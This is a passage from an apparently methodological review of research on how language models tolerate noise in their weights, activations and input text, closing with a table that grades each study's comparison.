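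Yang and colleagues use the language of pre-registration loosely. They call their prediction "pre-registered in logic", meaning that they derived it from the model's design before looking at patient data. They say that six types should match and two should not, but their list of predictions has four that should match, two that should not, and two that could go either way. Part of the pattern was also already known. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) had reported that the same model rarely produced similar-sounding words, and the later paper turns this anomaly into a prediction. The prediction has a clear rationale, but a dated record with one entry per type would have made it much easier to score.

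### Longer training

*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* found that weight noise of a fixed size did more damage to models trained on more text. These models shared a training recipe, so they have much more in common than models from different families. Researchers have to rule out two other explanations before attributing the extra damage to the amount of text. Weights can change size during training, which would make fixed noise relatively larger or smaller. Longer training also usually comes with a different learning-rate schedule, so researchers have to vary the schedule and the amount of text separately to know which one matters.

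The critical-noise results don't support a general claim that longer training makes models fragile. Critical noise fell in raw units during the later part of the OLMo-2 1B trajectory, but it was flat after normalization. In OLMo-3 7B, Reblitz-Richardson found that it rose from 5.29 at step 353,000 to 6.19 near step 1.4 million. That measurement also used raw noise, with only five checkpoints and the five-level grid, so the rise could again reflect a change in activation size. These results are compatible with the weight-noise result, because a probe can read a layer well while the model's own predictions become easier to damage. A claim about training length therefore has to specify where the noise is added.

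### Noisy input

Activation scale is not a problem when the noise is in the text, because every model can be given the same typos. The weak points of the comparison are the choice of typos and test.

Ryu and colleagues redrew the noise only for Llama-3.1-8B, the most fragile of their four bias judges. Across seeds, its number of fabricated verdicts had a mean of 275 and an SD of about 17, or 6% of the mean. If the other judges vary by a similar proportion, the difference between two single runs would have an SD of about 9%. Chance could then reverse the order of two judges with similar results, but it couldn't produce a several-fold difference. The assumption of similar variation is untested and is least safe for the judges with the fewest fabrications, whose counts would vary more in proportion. Redrawing the noise for the most robust judge would be a better use of one more run than a fifth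 draw for Llama.

The older Qwen generation lost nearly nine times as much to typos as the newer one. That direction is plausible, but the ratio isn't a reliable measure of how much Qwen improved because its denominator is so small. The larger typo comparison of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo doesn't support a single ranking of the families because the losses depended heavily on the task.

### The verdicts

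| Comparison | Difference reported | What the researchers repeated | Noise matched to scale? | Rule fixed beforehand? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE and OLMo-2 1B (Reblitz-Richardson) | OLMoE tolerates 4.2 times less noise | Ten noise draws | No; a later scaled test hit the top of the grid | None reported | Holds for raw noise in these two models; unproven for scaled noise and for sparse models generally |
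| OLMo-2 7B and 1B (*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*) | 7B tolerates about twice as much | Ten noise draws | No, and the grids differ | None reported | Unproven |
| Eight models from six families (*Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*) | 68-fold range for Gaussian noise | Fresh noise over at least 1,000 prompts | No for Gaussian noise, yes for dropout | None reported | Mostly activation scale; Seed-OSS-36B is the most tolerant on both measures |
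| StarCoder and five other families (Chen and colleagues) | StarCoder changes most | Several model sizes | Yes, by RMS | None reported | Unproven, because the measure depends on how much a model has memorized |
| OpenLLaMA and Pythia (Chen and colleagues) | Noise changes the mix of memorized text less in OpenLLaMA | Two size matches | Yes, by RMS | None reported | Suggestive |
| Qwen2.5 and other chat models (Shahani and Scheutz) | Only Qwen2.5 never gives coherent harmful answers under noise | 12 trials | Largely, by comparing two failures within each model | No; ranges chosen from pilot results | Plausible for this model; the cause is unknown |
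| LLaVA 1.6 13B and four 7B models (Yang and colleagues) | None claimed | 50 noise seeds for LLaVA 1.6 13B | Yes, multiplicative | For types of error, without a dated record | No difference between models shown |
| Shorter and longer pre-training (*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*) | More damage after longer training | Several amounts of text | No, fixed size | None reported | Direction plausible; the cause is open |
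| Four bias judges (Ryu and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B is the most fragile | Four noise draws for Llama only | Not needed | None reported | Large gaps probably hold; exact ratios don't |
| Qwen2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on typos | Nearly ninefold difference in losses | Nothing | Not needed | None reported | Direction plausible; the ratio is unreliable |
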